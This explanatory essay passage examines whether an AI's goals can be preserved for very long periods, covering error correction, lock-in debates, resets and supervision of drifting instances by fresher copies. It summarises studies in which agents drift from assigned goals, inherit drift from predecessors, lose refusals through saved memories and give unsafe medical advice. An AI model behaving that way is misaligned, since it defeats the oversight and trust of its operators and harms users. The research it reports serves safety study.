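In a comment on the paper, Finnveden calculated how well this would preserve a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years, assuming an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day and daily repairs. The rate should be conservative, because it comes from ordinary working memory, which is probably less stable than long-term storage. Three copies of each bit would still leave a million or more errors, but five would give the whole petabyte about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

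The same method works for a master version kept for a trillion years. Take a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A single copy would suffer about 240 flips on the first day. With three copies, the sum goes like this:

1. The chance that two particular copies of a bit both flip on the same day is (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 2.25 × 10⁻²².
2. Three different pairs could do this, so the chance per bit per day is 6.75 × 10⁻²².
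3. Across 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, this gives about 10⁻⁸ errors a day, or one every 250,000 years.
4. A trillion years is 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days, so the total is about 4 million errors.

Four million wrong bits is only one bit in every 4 million, so the model might behave much as before. But the master would fail its signature check after the first error. Adding more copies solves this problem quickly.

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that defeat the vote | Expected errors in a trillion years |
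|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 2 | 4 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 4 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the expected number of errors by a factor of about 20 billion and adds only four terabytes of storage. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion years is about 1 in 5,000.

The result depends on regular repairs as well as the number of copies. If the operator repaired the file once a year, five copies would accumulate about 26 errors instead of 0.0002, although seven copies would still be safe. Without any repair, each stored bit would flip about 5,500 times and no number of copies would help. Gács (1986) makes the same point about information held during a computation, which decays and "must be actively maintained". The calculation therefore doesn't apply to an unattended disk. Finnveden notes that error correction is useless if a whole magnetic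 drive loses its magnetism, and assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware.

Accidents can also destroy all the copies in one place. Finnveden supposes that each storage site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and that the operator restores it within a day. Five sites would then have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years without all failing at once. Over a trillion years that chance falls to about 69%, but a sixth site brings it back to 99.96%. Six sites with five copies each would need 60 terabytes in total, a trivial amount for any organisation that can run the model.

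Repetition is also far from the most efficient code. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved what became known as the noisy-channel theorem. A channel is anything that carries data and sometimes corrupts it, and storage counts, because it carries a file from one day to the next. Every channel has a capacity, the largest share of the bits that can carry useful data. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes the chance of an error as small as you like, provided it works on long enough blocks of data. If the channel flips each bit with probability *p*, its capacity is

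1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At the daily error rate here, the channel capacity is about 0.9999999994. Protecting the two-terabyte master against a typical day's flips therefore takes, in principle, about 9,000 extra bits, enough to locate 240 flips among 16 trillion positions. A day with 500 flips would almost certainly never occur in a trillion years, and a code able to repair that many needs about 22,000 extra bits, or less than three kilobytes. Handling the whole master as one block would be awkward, so real systems split files into smaller blocks and accept more overhead. Such a code also can't recover a burned disk, so the operator would still want copies at several sites.

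One reader asked whether a civilisation that spent most of its storage on redundancy would lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden agreed that storing everything 25 times would be a serious handicap, but thought that doing so for a few crucial files would take few resources. A master version is such a file. Finnveden also suggested that random errors might work like cancer and split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could conquer. In that case, even an institution with no interest in preserving its values would want to prevent errors.

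### Keeping computation exact

A perfectly stored master isn't much use if the machines running it make mistakes, and the circuits that count the votes can fail too. John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine kept its blueprint separate from its constructor, addressed this problem in lectures at Caltech. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he considered circuits built from simple parts called gates, each of which gives the wrong output with some fixed probability. He called the gates organs and the circuits organisms.

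Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each gate with a row of gates that do the same job in parallel. A layer of majority gates follows each step. Each majority gate takes three wires from the bundle as input and outputs the value that at least two of them carry, which brings the wires back towards agreement.

Suppose 5% of the wires in a bundle are wrong and each majority gate fails 1% of the time. The chance that at least two of a gate's three input wires are wrong is 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Adding the gate's own failures brings the error rate after the layer to 1.7%. Another layer reduces it to 1.1%, and it settles just above 1%. The gates keep making new errors, so the rate never reaches zero, but the errors don't build up, and nearly all the wires still carry the right value.

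This works only if the gates' failure rate is below a limit, which is one in six for majority gates with three inputs. Above the limit, each layer adds more errors than it removes, and the bundle drifts towards a state in which half the wires are wrong. Modern computer chips are so far below the limit that it poses no practical difficulty.

A long computation needs more protection than a short one, but only slightly more. For a computation of *w* operations to succeed, each operation's chance of failure has to be well below 1/*w*. That chance falls exponentially as the bundle gets wider, so the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of *w*. The protected computation therefore takes about *w* log *w* operations instead of *w*. If each extra wire cut the failure rate tenfold, for instance, 10²⁰ operations would need bundles of a little over 20 wires. A civilisation that did 10³⁰ operations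 a second for a trillion years would do about 3 × 10⁴⁹ operations and need bundles of a little over 50 wires.

Even this is often too pessimistic. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, recounts earlier results by von Neumann and others that the logarithmic factor is always enough and that some functions require it. Pippenger then shows that for many functions, and in a certain sense for almost all of them, the circuit needs to grow by only a constant factor, however large it is. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, a set of slides on von Neumann's work by Leverentz and Thomas (2018), gives the general lesson that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

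Finnveden relied on results of this kind to set aside mistakes in the vote-counting itself. Finnveden thought these mistakes should be negligible compared with the bit flips that cosmic rays cause, as long as the design avoids correlated errors, though it might need somewhat more than five copies. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how independent the errors really are.

### Errors that the copies share

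As with the shares of a signing key, the tiny numbers above hold only if the copies fail independently. Suppose one flip in a billion hits the same bit in every copy at once, perhaps because of a bug in the repair program. These shared flips would occur at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ per bit per day and leave about 88 million errors in the master over a trillion years. Using more than five copies would not remove any of them.

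Disasters are subject to the same limit. If an event that would destroy every copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, a trillion years would bring a thousand such events on average, and the chance of avoiding them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. For a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, the combined yearly risk from everything that could destroy all the copies must stay below about one in ten trillion.

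Nobody could confirm a figure like that by observation. Even a billion years without a disaster would show only that the yearly risk is probably below about three in a billion, a limit still some 30,000 times too high. The institution would have to rely on theory, and on having thought of every possible cause. It could also spread out through space so that fewer events could reach every copy, but a design mistake or an order from whoever controls the institution could still reach them all.

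So the calculation strongly supports a narrower claim, that random decay won't be what ends a well-maintained master version. This is worth knowing because for most of history information decayed every time somebody copied it. But nobody has a comparable calculation for the remaining risks.

### Changes that aren't errors

Error correction requires a reference to compare the data with. A stored bit can be checked against the other copies, but there is usually no equivalent reference for the effects of an AI's actions. Suppose developers trained the master version of the harbour's AI to keep ships' waiting times short, and this suited everybody for decades. Then traffic grows, and the surest way to shorten the queue is to turn small ships away. The error-correcting code doesn't detect this problem, because every bit of the master is still correct and all the copies agree.

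Whenever engineers add a layer to a computer system, the methods that correct errors in the layer below do very little in the new one, where it is also harder to say what counts as an error. Redundant bits catch flips in memory, and checksums catch damage to data on a network, but neither catches a virus that arrives undamaged. Scanners can catch known viruses, but not a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a neural network.

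Some critics go further and argue that an AI could never keep its own effects under control, because checking everything a piece of code does takes more code, which has effects too. This seems too strong. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules, and an institution might only have to keep a few large-scale outcomes within limits. But a thermostat depends on a reliable way to measure temperature, and nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI still has its original goals.

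Finnveden and colleagues write that error correction can preserve the information in a set of values without loss, but they concede that the values could still drift, because AIs have to keep learning about the world to pursue them. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, protecting that file would be enough. But humans, the only example of general intelligence they had, seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions, habits and patterns of thought. If AGI is similar, new experiences could shift its goals even if every computation were carried out perfectly.

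The paper therefore relies on other measures against drift, including resets, votes among AIs with different experiences, and asking a fresh copy of the original mind to decide difficult cases. A very cautious institution could also keep its AIs away from any input that might unsettle them. At the extreme, it could forbid all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could even halt technological progress, but that could be fatal if it left the institution stuck on Earth when the Sun expands.

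On the day the paper appeared, the computer scientist Wei Dai posted a case that these measures might not catch. A civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and the new design actually produces something else. The same flaw is widespread in the civilisation, so other AIs that check the argument would probably accept it too. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocks such arguments.

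Finnveden mostly agreed that this remains an open problem for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. They could repeat their reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. Finnveden thought that an "unreasonably conservative" institution could make the filter work by giving most AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology and letting none do anything that resembles ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. This seems to answer Dai's doubt about feasibility, but it has an enormous drawback, because the institution could pursue a goal for a trillion years without ever being able to notice that it had misunderstood the goal at the start.

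Free inquiry might also undermine the argument by making institutions converge. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions willing to follow philosophical arguments to any conclusion might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they began with. The claim that many different sets of values could be kept stable would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

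### Doubts about competition

Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of the lock-in argument, had expressed doubts about it before the paper came out. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series of essays on why this century may matter more than any other. He calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in the reasoning.

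Karnofsky asks why past emperors and dictators could not keep their societies from changing, and concludes that advanced technology could remove most of the obstacles. Digital minds need not age or die, so power would not have to pass to a new generation. A government could monitor everything in a virtual world and reset it if anything important changed. Natural events such as droughts would matter much less. Technology seems less likely to remove competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad.

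Competition might end anyway. Whoever first develops AI that automates research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress within months. The major powers could also agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky thinks any of these could happen but doesn't claim that one of them will. Finnveden likewise grants, in the discussion of the 2022 paper, that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

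If competition continues, Karnofsky expects the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings to fill most of the galaxy. This is selection among master versions. Even if each society preserved its own master perfectly, the galaxy's mix of goals would still change as some societies displaced others. Error correction can't prevent this, because the masters contain no copying errors to fix.

Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely with time. An open society could decide to lock itself in during any later year, and wanting to for only a few years could be enough, because it couldn't change back afterward. This argument holds only if lock-in almost never fails. If it sometimes failed, societies would move in both directions, and over a trillion years even rare failures would add up.

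### Later work at Forethought

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, restates the argument in a form close to a germline design. In its scenario, a dominant institution aligns an AGI with a constitution, gives it the means to enforce that constitution, and stores copies of its weights in several places. As the working AGIs learn and their weights change, the institution reloads the original to check that they still follow the original's goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

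MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody is able to leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but don't. He also defends a weaker claim than trillion-year stability. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and attributes less than half of that fall to the risk of human extinction or an AI takeover.

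The essay's most useful addition is "lock-in escape velocity." A government that can secure its power for ten years may use them to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40, so it doesn't need a trillion-year plan at the start. Thirty-seven such periods would cover more than a trillion years, and if each had a 99% chance of success, the whole series would have a 69% chance. The government wouldn't have to hold its yearly risk below one in ten trillion from the beginning, but it would face the same difficulty in later periods. A 1% risk over the first ten years is one in a thousand per year, while a 1% risk over the last period, which lasts nearly 700 billion years, is about one in 70 trillion per year. The government would have to halve its yearly risk with each new period, long after the easy improvements had run out.

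Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) questions the common view that people should put off all long-lasting agreements until they understand the post-AGI world better. Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows who will come out ahead, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. If everyone waits for certainty, they lose the chance to make such deals.

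A summary of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests limiting how much of the future anyone can stake, requiring proof that the parties understand the deal, and letting them void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. The last safeguard makes deals less stable but gives the parties a chance to correct mistakes. An operator who locks a goal into a master version faces the same trade-off, because any procedure for replacing a mistaken goal could also replace a good one.

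## Whether identical weights mean identical goals

A germline design preserves a file in order to preserve a goal. Machines use the file to carry out a computation, which turns an input into an output. The computation produces behaviour, meaning what instances do in a particular kind of situation, such as a request to write a computer virus. The goal is what the behaviour is supposed to achieve, including in situations that have never come up. The computation can change while the file stays the same, the behaviour can change while the computation stays the same, and the goal can change while the behaviour stays the same.

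| What stays the same | How an operator can check | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Compare hashes | The numbers that machines compute from it |
| The computation | Repeat an input and compare the outputs exactly | What instances do when their context differs |
| Behaviour in known situations | Repeat the old tests | What instances do in new situations |
| The goal | No reliable method | |

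### The same file, different computations

A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable word, but its answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

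Rounding can make identical weights produce different answers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order in which AI chips add numbers depends on how many requests they process together, so each user's answer depends slightly on how busy the service is. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

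Changing the number or type of chips also alters the rounding. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, this changes a token only if it shifts the probabilities by more than the gap between the two most probable tokens, and swapping "the" for "that" often does no harm. But when a model reasons at length, one early swap can change the rest of the reasoning.

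Processing a prompt in a batch occasionally changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts through three small models alone and in batches. Automated scoring flagged 63 possible changes, but only 17 were genuine, about 0.16% of the full test set. At that rate, if a million instances each received one such prompt a day, about 1,600 of their daily answers could depend on batch size. In a larger test with 15 models, safety answers changed no more often than answers to ordinary questions. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

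Rounding is probably the least worrying of these problems, because the differences it causes don't build up from one instance to the next unless somebody saves an unusual answer.

Faults in the software that runs a model can do more damage. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, and in August and early September 2025 three bugs made some answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another bug, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 problems from August 5 to September 4.

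Checking the weights would not have revealed any of this, because the bugs were elsewhere. Attestation would not have helped either if the faulty compiler was part of the approved software. Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A fault that slightly changed what instances aim for might be even harder to notice, because users complain about bad answers but may be happy with a good answer to a slightly different question.

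### The same computation, different behaviour

A model's output depends on everything in its context, even when the computation is perfect. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and found that the systems running the model were unaffected. One change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance on one of them. Another change contained a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

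Those changes affected how well Claude worked. Other experiments have looked at whether context can change what an agent works towards. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. During the simulation, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no orders to switch.

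The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. With a simple prompt, models meant to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling a model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift a lot.

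Models did worse when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already had. Every model drifted more often by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them.

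One possible explanation for the drift was that the instructions were by then far back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and found much less drift. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's past replies with random text. The more of its own replies the context contained, the more the agent drifted. This suggests that agents partly imitate their own past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

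Newer models resist direct pressure much better, but many still drift from their goal after taking over the work of an agent that has drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then gave the same models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Some models identified the correct goal but still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. When the record was longer and included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

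Memory can have a similar effect without any pressure to change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter coding model, work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and write down the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code:

| | Before | With the saved strategies | With a warning about memories |
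|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Wrote working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

All three conditions used the same weights. The warning, which told the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself, restored only part of the agent's original caution.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which past actions had earned good feedback. One medical agent, whose memories showed that patients liked reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. On average, 71.8% of the seven models' responses were unsafe, compared with none when the same models had no memories. The researchers designed these cases to mislead, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also followed one customer-service agent through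 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable at first, and a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. By round 60 it had suddenly become much worse, after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Agents can also get worse for reasons unrelated to memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a test in which agents handled a stream of emails that changed over time. Unsafe behaviour increased in the same way whether or not the agents had memory. Comparing instances minted with and without the old notes would separate the effect of memory from the effect of changing inputs.

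### The same behaviour, a different goal

Even if an operator solves all these problems, and instances respond to every familiar situation exactly as the first ones did, the world can change so that the same responses no longer serve the original goal. This happened with the harbour AI that started turning small ships away.

Learning can cause the same problem even if the world doesn't change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that no longer contains those things, it faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the room's atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined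 objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal and tests it on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the right-hand cell. It can tell when it is at either end, but the cells in between look alike. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. For each new cell, the method assigns a probability that it matches each old cell. It chooses these probabilities so that the four-cell and five-cell models can each be used to predict the results of moving left or right in the other as accurately as possible. The new right-hand cell matches the old one almost perfectly, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

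The goal was an easy one to translate, because both corridors have a right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same probabilities would give the following values:

| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it matches the old second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would value the new middle cell about half as much as the second. The original goal doesn't determine whether that is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take far too much computing for a realistic model of the world.

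An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, which don't change when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate that signal.

A master version that has to protect democracy would face a much harder translation. Suppose its founders train it on thousands of cases, such as rigged counts, cancelled elections and jailed opponents, until its judgments always match theirs. In every case, a voter is one living human. Centuries later, some citizens exist as software and can copy themselves. Just before an election with ten million voters, one such citizen makes 11 million copies of herself. Letting every copy vote would allow one citizen to decide the election, but letting none vote would leave 11 million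 people who could go on to live separate lives with no say in how they are governed.

The founders' principle was one person, one vote. The master may have learned from it that every mind should count, or that nobody should be able to buy or manufacture a majority. Both lessons led to the same answer in every case the founders considered, so none of their tests could show which one the master had learned. If they had trained two masters, both could have passed every test and then disagreed about whether each copy should get a vote. The founders might have disagreed about that too, in which case there was never a precise goal to preserve.

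### Whether goals could have a file of their own

Finnveden and colleagues raise, but don't rely on, the possibility that an AI could keep its goals in a separate file. The file might hold an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Learning new facts would not change the formula, so an institution would have much less need for outside checks on its AIs.

Today's models look more like the harder case, in which goals are mixed in with everything else. Their closest equivalent to a separate file of goals is the system prompt, which an operator can store exactly and put at the start of every context. The agents in the investment experiments had their goal written in the system prompt, but their behaviour moved away from it even though the text stayed in the context unchanged. Menon and colleagues also tested user messages that directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1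 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The effect of a written goal therefore depends on the model's weights, which contain tendencies of their own.

Some of those tendencies are quite strong. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily abandon instructions that conflict with security or privacy, but resist pressure to give up security or privacy. This is partly encouraging for a germline design, since it suggests that copying the weights exactly preserves some values that no prompt has to state. But an attacker can also use this tendency to make an agent drop an instruction, by arguing that following it would be insecure. The researchers found that violations tended to increase as agents read more such arguments.

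There is some evidence that particular dispositions are located in specific parts of a model. Kadadekar cites research in which a compact pattern of internal activity controlled whether a model refused requests, and other research in which small changes to the weights damaged safety but left most of the model's usefulness intact. If researchers could locate a model's goals as precisely, they could check them directly, but refusing is much simpler than having a goal. The memory experiment also suggests that protecting the relevant weights would not be enough, because Qwen3-Coder's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points with no change to its weights.

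Storing the goals in a separate file would not prevent an ontological crisis either. A formula that scores outcomes by how democratic they are needs a definition of democracy. If it uses the concept held elsewhere in the AI's mind, that concept can change as the AI learns, and the unchanged formula will then reward something different. If the file contains its own definition, that definition will eventually have to be applied to a case like the 11 million copies. De Blanc's agents have the separation that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and they still have to translate their goals. Separation would make accidental drift much easier to prevent, but the meaning of the goals would still be hard to preserve.

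### Asking a fresh copy

To handle new situations, Finnveden and colleagues propose asking a fresh copy of the stored mind about each difficult case. They contrast such a mind with the Bible, whose authors left too little detail for anyone to work out what they would have thought about modern technologies. The fresh copy would have had no chance to drift, and the institution would tell it whatever it needed to know.

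This improves on a written rule because the copy can ask questions and consider why the rule existed. In the democracy case, it could ask how similar the 11 million copies are, whether they can act independently, and why the citizen made them. But the copy knows only what somebody tells it about the intervening centuries, so whoever briefs it can influence its verdict.

Menon and colleagues' handover experiment is a rough test of this. A new model with no history of its own receives a clear statement of the goal and a record of what has happened so far, much as a retiring official would leave for a successor. It often carries on in the same wrong direction as its predecessor. But the effect depended heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told models to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent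 that had been under pressure to treat the sickest first. The researchers suspect that models recovered better there because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Questions about the future of democracy are presumably at least as complex as the fund task.

A briefing can also mislead without describing any bad conduct. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models choose worse tool settings when they have biased memories than when they have neutral ones or none. Biased memories had this effect in every model tested, even when they made up only a small part of what the model retrieved. A few slanted passages in a mostly fair briefing might therefore change a verdict.

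An agent's records can become slanted without anyone intending it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they become less accurate when the agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, for example by misstating how strongly a user prefers something. The remedy is to compare the current version with a reference record that nobody edits. An institution could keep all its original documents for this purpose, but a fresh copy of the AI couldn't read ten thousand years of them before each decision, so someone would have to choose which ones it saw.

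If the institution gives the copy a short briefing, whoever writes it has a lot of influence over the copy's answer. If the briefing is long enough for the copy to investigate independently, the copy may have to spend the equivalent of years learning about a strange world, which gives it much the same opportunity to drift as the instances it was supposed to check.

Finnveden and colleagues anticipate part of this and suggest starting several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the case. In the election, one accurate briefing might describe 11 million new citizens, and another might accurately describe one citizen trying to cast 11 million extra votes. If the copies still reach the same verdict, it probably didn't depend on the wording. They could still share a mistake if every briefing left out the same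 fact, or if the master had learned the wrong lesson from its training.

If the copies disagree, the institution has found a case that the preserved mind doesn't settle. Running the same briefing again might not help, since rounding differences alone could change a very close judgment. Doing the additions in a fixed order would make the answer repeatable but no better justified. Finnveden and colleagues note that a sufficiently conservative institution could choose a safe, imperfect solution to a dilemma it can't resolve. For example, it might forbid mass copying in the year before an election without deciding whether the copies should have a vote.

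## Periodic resets and what they discard

Institutions can ask a fresh copy about difficult cases, but ordinary instances handle most tasks, and they change as they work. A reset replaces an instance's state with a verified checkpoint. For a language model, that state is mainly its context and saved notes, plus any changes to its weights if it trains while it works. The harbour scheduler might stop every midnight and restart with the master's weights and the standard prompt, regardless of how well it had performed that day.

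Deletion, like a reset, ends an instance, but it does not replace it. Retraining produces new weights, whereas a reset returns to old ones. A rollback of the whole population returns every instance to an earlier master version, usually because somebody has found a fault in the current one. Resets can follow a schedule, so they don't depend on anyone noticing a fault. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary software between returning to a checkpoint after a failure, which is corrective, and a planned restart, which is preventive.

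### Shulman's proposal and Hanson's reply

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed resets for emulated human workers, partly to raise their output. People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, distracted or bored. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that moment, delete it when the task was done, and give the computer to another copy. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the job required, and the employer would then save its state and use copies of it for the separate parts. Shulman thought the method might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

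The same procedure would produce workers with known motives. Every copy would start with the motives of the saved state, which the employer could study by testing copies in staged situations and inspecting their software. Experience might change a copy's values, so the employer would delete it before that happened. A government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of such copies and keep replacing each one from the same saved state, "preventing ideological drift". Shulman recognized that this could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

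Forgetting can even be useful. Shulman imagined two distrustful countries that inspect each other for banned weapons. If the inspectors are AIs that regularly return to a saved state, each country can let them in with less fear that they will pass on its military secrets.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson replied that a system of brief copies from one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson also doubted that a large mind's values separate easily from the rest of it, and expected that finding and removing differences in values would often be expensive. He argued that humans have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further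 in that direction would probably reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. In his view, most of the gains from coordination were available more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade.

Contracts are a good answer to Shulman's economic argument, but they don't help much if a worker's goals may change after it signs. The point about innovation is harder to dismiss. Shulman's snapshots address part of it, because an operator can train one specialist, test it, and reset its copies to that state. But a thousand specialities then need a thousand tested checkpoints, and some knowledge, such as what is happening in the harbour this week, is out of date before anyone can test it.

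AI companies have since tried resets for reasons close to Shulman's first one. Anthropic found that models lost coherence on long tasks as their context filled up, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up early when it seemed to be near its context limit. Clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with a structured handover fixed this. But the next model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on one project for weeks. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle began fresh. Cursor still needed fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision.

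The productivity argument for resets may get weaker as models improve. An operator that still resets instances to protect their goals might then be at a disadvantage to competitors that have stopped doing resets.

### Supervision by fresher systems

Finnveden and colleagues don't think an institution could reset everything constantly and still act competently. They would divide the work by how much context it needs, and frequently reset the instances that need little context to a well-tested state. Frequent resets give these instances less time to stray. They also make the state easier to test, because testers only have to cover inputs short enough to fit between two resets.

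Some work can't be cut up this way, because a researcher may have to think about a design for months. Finnveden and colleagues propose that copies that have spent much less time on the subject supervise the researcher and approve every new insight or design. These supervisors might not be able to tell whether each step was good, but they could block anything catastrophic. The general rule is to give more power to systems that have barely changed than to those that have been learning for a long time.

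It is hard to decide how much the supervisor should know. If it reads everything the researcher has read, the same argument may mislead both, but if it reads very little, it may approve a design it doesn't understand. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use interpretability tools to watch for changes in the researcher's goals without seeing the reasons for them. They also accept that testers could drift. If even a few testers suspected this, they could raise the alarm, and the institution would reset both the researcher and the testers. This safeguard fails if the argument convinces every tester.

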